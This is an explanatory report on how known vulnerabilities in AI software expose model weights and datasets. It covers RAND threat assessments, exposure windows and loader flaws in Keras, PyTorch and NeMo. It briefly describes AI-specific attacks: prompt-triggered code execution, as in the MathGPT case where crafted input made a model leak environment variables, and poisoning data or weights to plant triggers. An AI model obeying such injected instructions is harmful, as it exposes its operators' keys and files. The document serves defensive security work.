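# How Known Software Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Weights and Training Data

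## Weights, training data and the software around them

An AI model consists of an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model. A training dataset is the set of text, images or other examples a model learns from, which people and programs have collected, filtered and labeled. Some developers publish both the weights and the training data. Others keep them private, which is reasonable given how much weights cost to produce. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

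Weights and datasets are handled by ordinary software, including operating systems, file storage, job schedulers and inference servers (programs that load a model's weights and use the model to answer requests). All of this software has flaws. A known vulnerability is a publicly reported security flaw, whether or not a fix exists. A fix, called a patch, protects a system only once it is installed there. Until then, an intruder may be able to use the flaw to get closer to the weights or data.

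### Weights and datasets as files

A model's size on disk depends on how many parameters, or learned numbers, it has. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving the progress of training runs, calculates the size for a model with Φ parameters. The working weights, in a 16-bit number format, take 2Φ bytes. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, keeps a 32-bit master copy of them and two running statistics per parameter, which together add 12Φ bytes. A checkpoint, or full snapshot of a training run, therefore takes 14Φ bytes. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the weights take 350 GB and a checkpoint takes 2.45 TB; *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on shrinking checkpoints, gives 2.3 TB for the checkpoint. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 16-bit weights, which are a seventh of the checkpoint.

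Newer models have more parameters but often use fewer bytes for each. NVIDIA's model card *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* lists 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek published in April 2026. At 16 bits each, the parameters would take up 3.2 TB. A forum comment on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, puts the files at 865 GB, or about half a byte per parameter. This is weak evidence, but the figure is plausible if DeepSeek stores most of the weights in roughly four bits each. RAND assumes that frontier models, the most capable of their time, run to terabytes and that their size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. Using fewer bits per parameter reduces that protection somewhat.

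Dataset sizes vary more. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates them from token counts (a token is a word or a piece of one) at 4 bytes per token. One open model's first training stage used 8 trillion tokens, or 32 TB. Its post-training data, the later and more selective material that includes instruction-following examples, came to 37.5 billion tokens, or 150 GB. Developers probably put the most thought per byte into this post-training data, which is about 200 times smaller than the first-stage text and correspondingly easier to copy.

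Preparation shrinks the files further. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes reducing just under 2 TB of program code in binary form to 25 GB by converting it into tokens and dropping everything that training did not need. A dataset's size also does not show whether anyone needs to steal it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents 8 TB of public-domain and openly licensed text that anyone can download. RAND points out that private training data also often come from public sources or commercial suppliers. An outsider cannot simply download the results of selecting, cleaning and labelling that data.

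### Where the copies lie and who reads them

RAND lists five environments where a developer must protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use by the developer, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and the machines of any other organization that runs the model itself.

Copies of a model's weights accumulate fastest during training. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a Korean cluster of 504 graphics processors (GPUs) on which several companies trained a 102-billion-parameter model. In 55 days the cluster wrote 523 checkpoints to a single network file system, one about every 2.2 hours in the main phase. The storage in use grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, or roughly 1 TB per checkpoint, mostly because nobody deleted the old ones. Each checkpoint contains a working model, and a late one is close to the finished version.

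Developers keep checkpoints to recover from failures, pause a run for a more urgent job, debug, and study how a model changed during training, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025). A checkpoint may consist of hundreds or thousands of files, each containing a fragment of the model. Han and colleagues built a system that stores checkpoint data in the memory of the training machine, in the memory of a neighboring machine and in remote storage.

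Datasets spread in a similar way. The team that cut its data to 25 GB recommends copying a small enough dataset to every training machine, because hundreds of machines reading from one network store slow each other down. An intruder on any one of those machines then finds the whole dataset. On the Swiss supercomputer Alps, where engineers trained the open model Apertus, datasets went to fast solid-state storage and checkpoints to high-capacity disks. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), unrelated jobs shared the same global file system, so file permissions rather than separate equipment had to keep users apart. Outside firms hold data as well. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) credits the company DatologyAI with curating all the pretraining data for a model that learned from 17 trillion tokens.

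There are also unplanned copies. RAND mentions backups, research teams' local copies, leftover checkpoints and "temporary" copies that outlive their purpose. A security team may not know that these copies exist, in which case it won't treat patching the machines that hold them as urgent.

Few people need to read the files. A training job must read and write the full weights, an inference server must read them when it starts, and researchers who fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) need a program that can read and write them. Most other users need only the model's answers. RAND likewise observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. Training jobs read the datasets, as do the people who curate and inspect the data. Storage and backup administrators can often read everything, whether or not their work requires it.

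### The supporting software, layer by layer

Several layers of software sit between a request from the internet and a weight file on a disk. If an intruder gains remote code execution in one of them, meaning they can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network, they start with the same access as that layer.

| Layer | What it does | What an intruder there could reach |
|---|---|---|
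| Operating system and GPU driver | Run every program on a machine and pass work to its GPUs | Everything in that machine's memory and on its disks, including weights in use |
| Container | Packs a program with its libraries and separates it from other programs | The folders and access keys that the operator gave the container, and the whole machine if another flaw breaks the separation |
| Storage | Holds datasets, checkpoints and backups for many machines | The files themselves, without any need to enter a GPU machine |
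| Job scheduler | Assigns machines to jobs and starts them | Every machine that accepts its jobs, with those jobs' file permissions |
| Experiment tracker | Records the settings, results and often the saved models of each run | Saved models, the locations of datasets, and stored access keys |
| Model loader | Reads a weight file into memory | Whatever the account that loads the file may read |
| Inference server | Keeps the weights in memory and answers requests | The loaded weights, and users' requests and answers |
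| Gateway | Checks incoming requests and forwards them to inference servers | Customers' requests and keys, and a network path to the servers behind it |

An attack on model weights can start on a machine that does not store them. A gateway, for example, normally holds no weight files, so an intruder there would have to move to other machines inside the same organization, which is called lateral movement. The last step is exfiltration, copying data out of the organization without permission.

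Real deployments mix these layers. A sample command on Hugging Face for running DeepSeek-V4-Pro starts an inference server in a container and gives that container access to the host's folder of downloaded models and the user's access token. The server accepts connections on every network address of the machine. This setup is convenient and mostly harmless for a public model, but if the same folder holds private weights, a single flaw in the inference server would put both the weights and the token within an intruder's reach.

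RAND lists published flaws in several layers of the hardware and software that AI models run on. LeftoverLocals, a GPU vulnerability from January 2024, let one program read graphics memory that belonged to another, which could include model weights. In the same month, researchers found four critical flaws in MLflow, an experiment tracker. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which loads models, had a remote code execution flaw in December 2023, as did the inference server TorchServe. The distributed-computing framework Ray had several vulnerabilities.

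Pickle, a common Python format for saved objects, exposes model loaders to attack because its files can carry instructions that run as soon as a program opens them. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes how attackers upload such files to public repositories and wait for a developer to load one. Pickle was designed to allow this, so a routine patch does not remove the danger. Teams have to switch to a format such as safetensors, which stores the model's weights without executable code.

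Much of this software is also very new. Lablup's cluster ran a development build of PyTorch, the standard library for training models, dated August 30, 2025, and a container image from the same month. The operators had just received a new generation of NVIDIA hardware and had compatibility problems, which is probably why they did not wait for a finished release. A team in that position is less free to change versions when a security fix arrives, because every change may break a training run that took months to get working.

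### From discovery to an installed fix

Public disclosure of a vulnerability begins when a researcher, a user or one of the vendor's own engineers finds the flaw and reports it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes the next steps in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. An authorized body, which may be the vendor, reserves a public identifier for the vulnerability, called a CVE, such as CVE-2023-48022. It then publishes the record with a description and at least one public reference. Meanwhile, the researcher may send the vendor a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw, to help with the patch.

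An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain unauthorized access or take unauthorized action. It can appear before the report, between the report and the patch, or after the patch, when attackers compare the old and new versions to see what the vendor fixed. CISA (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation. The last step is installing the patch on each machine, which is up to the software's user.

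Four situations look alike from outside but call for different responses.

- A patch exists and the user has not installed it. The breach of the password manager LastPass began, in RAND's account, with a media program on an employee's home computer; the patch was more than two years old.
- The flaw is public but the vendor has no complete patch. Microsoft took months to repair ProxyNotShell properly while attackers were using it on a large scale. Diligent updating does not help here, and users have to disconnect the software, restrict access to it or change its settings.
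- In a zero-day, neither the vendor nor the security community has yet identified or fixed the flaw. These can last: a RAND study of 2017 put the median time from an exploit developer's discovery to discovery by an outsider at five years.
- The software has no flaw, but somebody has set it up wrongly. In 2017 attackers broke into nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases whose owners had left them open without a password, and demanded ransom. No CVE or patch covers such a misconfiguration.

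### Severity scores and the KEV catalog

No organization patches everything at once, so security teams rank flaws, usually by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or more means "critical", often because any outsider could take control of the system. RAND counts almost 30,000 reports of critical vulnerabilities over a decade, about 3,000 a year. By contrast, AttackerKB, a crowdsourced database, listed at least 186 vulnerabilities of any severity that were discovered in 2022 and that attackers had used. That count is certainly incomplete, but the gap is wide enough to show that a high score is a poor predictor of attack. A general score also leaves out whether the affected machine can read a weight file.

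CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which dates from 2021 according to SecurityWeek, lists flaws that attackers have exploited or tried to exploit. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that real attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch or removal of the product. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot (a decoy machine), but scanning, security research and a published proof of concept do not. SecurityWeek found flaws in the catalog that researchers had discovered more than a decade earlier.

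A listing in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is good evidence that attackers use a flaw in AI software, but the absence of a listing proves little, since an attack inside a private training cluster is recorded only if somebody notices it and tells CISA. In June 2026 CISA made KEV status one of four factors that US federal agencies use to set their patch deadlines. The others are the exposure of the machine, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them.

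### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a system can be attacked through a known vulnerability:

exposure window = date of the fix on that system − date of the first usable exploit

The window is zero if the fix comes first. If attackers already had an exploit when the flaw became public, the window starts that day, because the flaw was a zero-day until then.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher publishes a flaw in an inference server on March 3, the vendor releases a patch on March 10, and a working exploit appears on March 14. A laboratory patches its public servers on April 9, so their window of exposure, measured from the working exploit to the patch's installation, is 26 days. A research machine with a copy of the same weights runs the old version until June 1, so its window is 79 days. If an intruder can reach that machine, the weights' window is also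 79 days. The vendor's speed affects these windows only by setting the earliest date the laboratory can install the patch.

The start of these windows is hard to date because attackers do not announce their exploits. Anyone measuring them has to use a recorded date instead, such as the CVE's publication or the first observed attack, so the true window may be longer. A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. In its June 2026 directive, CISA therefore tells agencies to check, in certain cases, whether someone broke in before the patch.

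### Copying, alteration and loss of service

Once an attacker has copied weights or training data, patching the vulnerability does not restore their confidentiality. The owner still has the files and may not notice the theft. RAND argues that an attacker with the weights needs only two other things: the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to the stolen copy.

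An intruder with write access could compromise integrity by changing the weights so that the model misbehaves on a particular trigger, or by planting misleading examples in a dataset before training. Cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change when the file changes, help to detect such tampering. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a training dataset of about 805 billion tokens in 806 hashed files. Checking files against their hashes catches changes made after the hashes were computed, provided that the intruder cannot replace the hashes too, but it does not prevent or detect copying.

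An intruder can harm availability by deleting or encrypting the files, or by taking over the GPUs for other work. Large training runs are fragile because all the machines work in step, so one that stops can halt the rest. Checkpoints limit the damage, and loading one took a median of 31 minutes in Lablup's cluster. But each spare copy kept to guard against loss also gives a thief another chance to steal the files.

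## Expert assessments of how weights could be stolen

By 2024, the public record included one clear leak of a leading AI model and arguably a second. Two cases are too few to calculate how often any kind of attack succeeds. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that supplied much of the previous section's detail, collected experts' judgments instead.

The researchers interviewed 32 people, though they give the number as 31 in their conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. So more than half work or have worked at frontier AI organizations. They know things outsiders don't, but they may also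 have a stake in how exposed those organizations look.

### Attackers and attack vectors

Nevo and colleagues sort attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to what a single operation can draw on.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
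| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money and skill but already have access |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
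| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks and human intelligence (such as bribery). A vector made the list if the researchers found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for undisclosed attacks that used it.

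### What a score means

Each attack vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, representing the chance that a single operation succeeds against an arbitrary target. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from at most 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5. The assumed target is an average technology company with only the security measures common to all such companies, including fairly frequent software updates.

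An attack counts as successful here if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it falls well short of stealing them. Running code on a company device counts if it gives the attacker a foothold for further attacks, but not if it only reaches a random device with no useful permissions. Multiplying the scores along a chain of attacks doesn't give the chance of a complete theft, because each score already accounts for the attacker's ability to carry out the attacks that must come first.

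Repeated attempts raise the chance of theft. If five attackers each have a 20 percent chance of success, the top of the band for a score of 1, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts are not independent, since one well-patched server can stop all five. Even so, a score of 1 does not mean that a company facing many amateurs is safe.

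### Known flaws in the ranking

Three of the 38 vectors bear directly on known flaws. The table below gives their scores, with three other vectors for comparison.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in the machine-learning stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
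| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Unpatched software is among the easiest ways for weak attackers to get in. Only two other vectors in the study, social engineering and exposed credentials, score a 3 for amateurs. For a lone professional (OC2), only unpatched software and social engineering reach 4.

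The scores also roughly indicate how much patching helps. If a company installs every patch immediately, an attacker who relies on software flaws needs a zero-day. The amateur's score then drops from 3 to 1 and the lone professional's from 4 to 2, while the syndicate's stays at 4 and the state agencies' at 5. Price partly explains this difference. Nevo and colleagues report that individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so even the cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget. Stronger attackers still risk revealing a zero-day each time they use it, but the experts evidently did not expect that risk to stop a syndicate.

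Attacks on unpatched software show how long old flaws stay useful to attackers. The SamSam ransomware used flaws from 2010 to 2012 in attacks between 2015 and 2018, and reportedly earned its makers $5.9 million. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, became public in 2014, and many systems remained vulnerable long after it was patched. Toolkits for testing a network's defenses, such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, let people with very little expertise probe for a wide range of known flaws. None of these attacks involved model weights. The LastPass breach probably comes closest to how such a theft might go. The attacker got in through an outdated media program on an employee's home computer, recorded the employee's keystrokes, and used the stolen password to reach sensitive company data. An engineer with access to weights could also have outdated software on a home computer.

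Reported flaws without a full patch score lower than unpatched software for every class except OC5, even though users can't simply install a fix for them. This is probably because the score includes the chance that the target has the flaw at all. At any moment, there are fewer flaws without a full patch than old ones that someone has neglected to fix.

Some known flaws last because they are part of the design. Spectre and Meltdown exploit the way modern processors run instructions ahead of time. The first weaponized exploit did not turn up until 2021, and researchers kept finding similar flaws, including a new batch in August 2023. Other flaws last because many companies have to fix them. PixieFail, a set of flaws in widely used startup firmware, became public in January 2024 before all the affected vendors had written fixes. Vendors also keep old versions of protocols with known weaknesses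 available so that customers with old devices can still connect. In a downgrade attack, the intruder forces a system to use one of these versions.

Nevo and colleagues also put flaws in Fortinet's remote-access products in this group, although attackers exploited those in the days after a patch came out, which makes them a case of unpatched software. The difference is small in practice, since almost every customer is still exposed on the day a patch appears.

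The machine-learning stack is the hardware and software that teams use to train and run models. The study's examples are mostly the flaws in TorchServe, MLflow, Transformers and graphics memory described in the previous section. Under this heading, the researchers cite no attack that used them. They argue that examples are scarce because the field is young, and that its youth probably also makes AI infrastructure more vulnerable than other software. As evidence, they cite frequent serious flaws in graphics drivers and the sprawling dependencies of PyTorch, TensorFlow and NVIDIA's CUDA. Their argument is plausible, but expert opinion can't settle it, and counting flaws and attacks would test it better.

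The row is also easy to misread because it covers flaws that attackers discover themselves as well as those already published. An amateur who finds an outdated copy of MLflow on the internet and runs a ready-made exploit is attacking unpatched software, so the relevant score is nearer 3 than 1. The score rises from 2 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, perhaps because the researchers think these attacks take less skill in finding flaws but more knowledge of machine learning, which a team of ten is more likely to have.

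### How firm the judgments are

The experts first gave their own estimates of feasibility. In later rounds, RAND showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally it held workshops with experts. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some answered in words or ranges, so each published number is a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. The researchers disregarded any claim contradicted by recorded attacks.

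This procedure is reasonable for collecting scattered knowledge, but it may exaggerate agreement. People who have seen a tentative score tend to judge in relation to it, and the score doesn't change if an expert stays silent. The final table doesn't include ranges or show how many experts supported each number.

The experts agreed most about ordinary digital attacks, including the exploitation of software flaws, and about attackers up to OC3. They differed widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and what the strongest states can do. Some thought an outsider could easily reconstruct a model's weights from its answers, while others thought this was obviously infeasible. Most agreed that nobody knew much about the AI-specific vectors. The study's scores for weak attackers exploiting unpatched software are therefore among its firmest. Its scores for the machine-learning stack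 are much less certain, and Nevo and colleagues marked them as likely to change very rapidly.

All the scores are judgments. A 4, for example, is an estimate that between 60 and 80 percent of operations would succeed, not a measured rate. The researchers' counts of the vectors feasible only for states also differ. Their summary gives about a dozen and the main text gives eight, while their table has nine that score 1 for every class below OC4. None of the nine concerns a known software flaw, so the discrepancy matters little here, but it is a reason not to base precise calculations on the table.

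The researchers think they may have underestimated the threat. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so an additional attack costs them far less than developing one from scratch. For a frontier laboratory, the study could overestimate or underestimate the threat, because such a laboratory probably defends itself better than the average company in the study but also attracts attackers who are willing to spend more.

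The scores also date from mid-2024. CISA's 2026 warning that AI may speed up exploitation suggests that the figures for amateurs and lone professionals are the most outdated, because ready-made help benefits unskilled attackers most. The ranking of vectors for a given attacker will probably stay accurate longer than the percentages.

### Why weights, and whether the argument holds for datasets

RAND studied weights rather than training data or architecture for two reasons. First, weights are valuable because they combine the computing power, data and improvements in training methods that went into a model, and a thief who has them can skip all of that work. Second, weights looked easier to defend. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many people need to know it. Training data come from public and commercial sources, so the developer never had sole control of them.

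The argument about control holds for scraped text that anyone could collect again, but not for a dataset that a company has filtered, labelled or commissioned itself, because the finished version may exist only on the company's and its contractors' machines. Size does not protect such a dataset either, because the 150 GB of post-training data described earlier is about a sixth of the reported size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights.

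Access to training data is also harder to restrict than access to weights. A developer can put weights behind an interface that never releases them, but people who label, check and select training examples have to see those examples. This supports RAND's view that data are harder to protect, but it does not make the data less valuable to a thief.

The argument about value is stronger. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a dataset is useful only to someone who can afford to train a model. That is a small obstacle for a rival company with its own GPUs, which may gain more from the data because they can improve several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* between stolen weights, which give a thief a working model, and stolen know-how, which helps a thief build new ones.

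That RAND report covers algorithmic insights, meaning the unpublished techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It counts new methods of cleaning and selecting data as insights, but not raw datasets. A curated dataset is more than raw data, and a skilled reader could infer some of the selection rules from it, but neither study scored its theft. The 2024 scores for software flaws probably apply to datasets too, since datasets are stored on the same file systems and behind the same servers as weights.

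### Know-how on researchers' machines

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Only one had expertise in AI research. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack vector was feasible for each class of attacker. The researchers then converted the combined answers to a five-point scale.

The result is a catalog of 44 vectors in the same nine categories. The researchers describe 38 as inherited from the 2024 study and six as new: former employees, drawing insights from people in conversation, shoulder surfing, surveillance from outside and inside the premises, and poisoned training data that make a model leak insights. The inherited 38 do not exactly match the original 38, since password guessing and bulk access to zero-days, for example, are missing from the new list.

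Software flaws matter somewhat less for stealing know-how, because a thief may need only a short conversation to get it. The experts ranked human intelligence as the greatest threat. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call unpatched software one of the most common entry points for attackers of every class, and they expect research environments to be especially exposed. Researchers may work from home or on personal devices, and their teams often prioritize working tools and easy collaboration over quick patching. The variety of machine-learning software adds more gaps.

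Checkpoints or dataset samples that a researcher keeps on such a machine may be less well protected than systems at the average company in the 2024 study.

### Weaknesses that a patch cannot remove

Most of the flaws described so far are mistakes in code or hardware, which a vendor can at least try to correct. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND report by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues published on July 30, 2026, examines weaknesses of generative AI systems themselves. It identifies 31 classes, most of which come from the data, the model's design or the way the model learns. Many are only partly patchable and can persist from one version of a model to the next. The report recommends clear criteria for cataloging them. Until such criteria exist, a company that scans its systems for known CVEs will probably miss many of these weaknesses.

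Alhajjar and colleagues find the greatest overall risk in training data. This does not contradict RAND's earlier focus on weights, because the danger they describe is tampering with the data, which is a separate problem from theft. Poisoned examples can create a lasting weakness in every model trained on them.

Weaknesses of this kind can still help a thief when a model can run code. The 2024 study scores prompt-triggered code execution, in which an attacker's carefully worded input makes a model run harmful commands, at 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 for the five classes. In one real case, an attacker targeted MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python programs. The attacker got it to write code that exposed the application's environment variables, where programs often keep access keys. No patch reliably stops a model from following a malicious instruction, but the operator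 can limit which files and keys the resulting code can reach.

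## Studies of flaws in AI software and its dependencies

The 2024 RAND study argued that AI infrastructure is probably more vulnerable than other software, partly because it is so new. Studies of the code can test part of that claim. Researchers who examined model loaders found serious flaws, some of them in settings documented as protective. These studies mostly do not establish how often attackers use such flaws.

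### Four routes from a flaw to the files

An intruder who takes over a program that loads weights can open any file that program can. Four classes of flaw in AI software give an intruder this control or something close to it.

Some model files run code when a program loads them. The pickle format allows this by design, and other formats allow it when the loader has a bug. Suppose a researcher at an AI company downloads a public model to compare it with the company's own. If the file is malicious, its code runs under the researcher's account and can copy any checkpoint, dataset sample or access key that the account can open. The company's firewall may not help, since the researcher brought the file inside.

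Many inference servers and experiment trackers don't require users to log in unless the operator sets that up. Ray also shipped without authentication. This is fine on a private network where everyone may use the server, but not if the operator connects it to the internet or an intruder gets into the network. An exposed tracker is especially dangerous because it is designed to list training runs and let users download saved models. RAND's list includes four critical flaws in MLflow, which is an experiment tracker. Strangers can normally use an exposed inference server only to get answers from the model and free computing power, unless its management functions are also exposed or it has a code execution flaw.

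Containers share the host machine's operating system kernel, so their isolation depends on that kernel and the container tools. A GPU machine also needs a driver and a toolkit that connects containers to the GPU, and both have high privileges. A flaw in any of these parts may let code escape from its container to the host. If several teams or customers share the machine, an attacker may then be able to read their files and the model weights in their programs' memory. Customers who rent only a container depend on the provider to install patches.

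Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make a server fetch an address of the attacker's choice. AI servers often need to fetch things, such as an image that a user wants described or a model in remote storage. But many cloud machines can also reach an internal address that issues temporary credentials to the programs running on them. If the server fetches that address and returns the result, the attacker can use the credentials to download any checkpoints or datasets they give access to, directly from cloud storage and without running commands on the GPU machine. Restricting the credentials' permissions limits the loss even before the server is patched.

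### Testing the model loaders

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reviews five widely used frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model-sharing hubs. It assumes an attacker who can publish or send a malicious file but can't access the victim's machine or change its settings.

Some saved model files contain everything a program needs to rebuild the model, while others contain only weights and require the user to get the architecture's code elsewhere. Weights-only files are safer to load, but the separate code may also be malicious. Formats also differ in whether they store the model as code, as pickle does, or as data, such as JSON text. Keras's safe_mode and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, both rely on JSON and are advertised as secure ways to load a complete model.

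The researchers read the source code of Keras and Skops by hand and found six zero-days. Each let an attacker run arbitrary code when someone loaded a malicious file. Before this work, Keras's current file format and safe mode had no CVEs, and Skops had only one.

Three of the flaws were in Keras. In one, a file could name Python functions from outside Keras as if they were parts of the model. Keras 3.9 fixed this by restricting files to a short list of trusted modules. The researchers then got around the fix by misusing functions inside Keras, including one that turned off safe mode. A researcher at the security company JFrog independently reported part of the second problem, and the maintainers responded with stricter checks and a list of blocked functions.

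The third Keras flaw was simpler, in that the loader ignored safe_mode without warning when a user loaded a model in Keras's older HDF5 format. Google's security team, which coordinates reports about Keras, declined to fix this and said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3.

Skops requires users to approve unfamiliar components before it loads them. In two of the flaws, the approval check and the loader relied on different parts of the file, so a user could approve something harmless and load something dangerous. The maintainers worked with the researchers and fixed both in version 0.12.0. In the third flaw, a function that generates a model's documentation silently switched to a pickle-based loader for some files. Since version 0.13.0, users have to allow this explicitly.

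Storing a model as data didn't prevent these attacks because the loaders turned the data back into running code. A less expressive format gives an attacker fewer ways to run code. ONNX, for example, builds models from a limited set of predefined operations, which makes code execution unlikely but also makes the format much less useful for training.

Safety labels may also make people less careful. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 44 worried about malicious code when Keras's safe mode was off, but only 8 did when it was on. They recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the change is large. Someone who trusts the setting is more likely to load a stranger's model on a machine that can also read private weights.

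### Why a safe-loading setting needs patches

A safe-loading setting runs code that inspects a file and determines what to allow. That code can have bugs that an attacker can trigger with a specially designed file. Turning the setting on doesn't update the code, so users with an old version still have its bugs.

PyTorch saves models with pickle, and its weights_only setting restricts pickle to simple values and tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces an advisory by the researcher Ji'an Zhou, who showed that a malicious file could still run commands under weights_only and noted that PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed.

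MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw in the same setting, which affected every PyTorch version before 2.10.0, including 2.6.0. Through it, a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in the "trixie" release of the Debian operating system is vulnerable, so its users were protected from the 2025 flaw but not this one. CISA's assessment of January 30, 2026, attached to MITRE's record, listed no known exploitation.

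Cherny's *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (2026) reports what may be a third flaw. It says weights_only doesn't check whether the size a file claims for its data matches the data it contains, which can let a malicious file read and write memory it shouldn't. Cherny, who works for the security company Cato Networks, told Meta in December 2025, and Meta closed the report as out of scope on January 29, 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5024 · Facebook · Pytorch* (2025) attributes CVE-2026-24747 partly to poor checking of the same kind of information, so the two may be the same flaw. Cherny gives neither a CVE nor a fixed version for the flaw she reports, so users of PyTorch 2.10.0 may not be protected from it.

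Users can also be slow to install the fixes. Digregorio and colleagues found that after the release of Keras 3.9, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most of the newer ones. Downloads are a crude measure, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but they suggest that many users stayed on old versions.

### NeMo and the files around the weights

A safetensors file holds no executable code, but programs often need more than the weights to build a model. They read the settings they need from metadata in the same file or an accompanying one, and the code that does this can have flaws.

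Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found the same mistake in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and a Swiss university. Each passed a model's metadata to a function in the configuration library Hydra. The developers apparently expected that function to build only parts of the model, but it could call any Python function named in the metadata. Uni2TS and FlexTok were vulnerable even though they load only safetensors files. Switching from pickle to safetensors is still worthwhile, but the software that reads the metadata also needs patches.

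The NeMo flaw had probably existed since 2020, and by January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format. Palo Alto Networks also counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use. Almost 50 of them depend on Hydra in some way, though many may use it safely.

Cherny found a different problem in NeMo. Some models on Hugging Face come with their own Python code, and a setting called trust_remote_code, which is normally off, controls whether a program runs it. Several of NeMo's import functions turned the setting on automatically, so importing a malicious model ran its code. Cherny reported this on September 10, 2025, and disclosure followed 160 days later, on February 17, 2026. Users had no public advisory during that time.

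NVIDIA has had to fix NeMo repeatedly. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists four flaws from an August 2025 bulletin, and Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) links two more to the December bulletin. *CVE-2025-33236* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists Cherny's flaw. The UAE Cyber Security Council later warned of another, in how NeMo handles saved objects from untrusted sources.

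| Software | Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | CVE-2025-32434 | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 | OSV |
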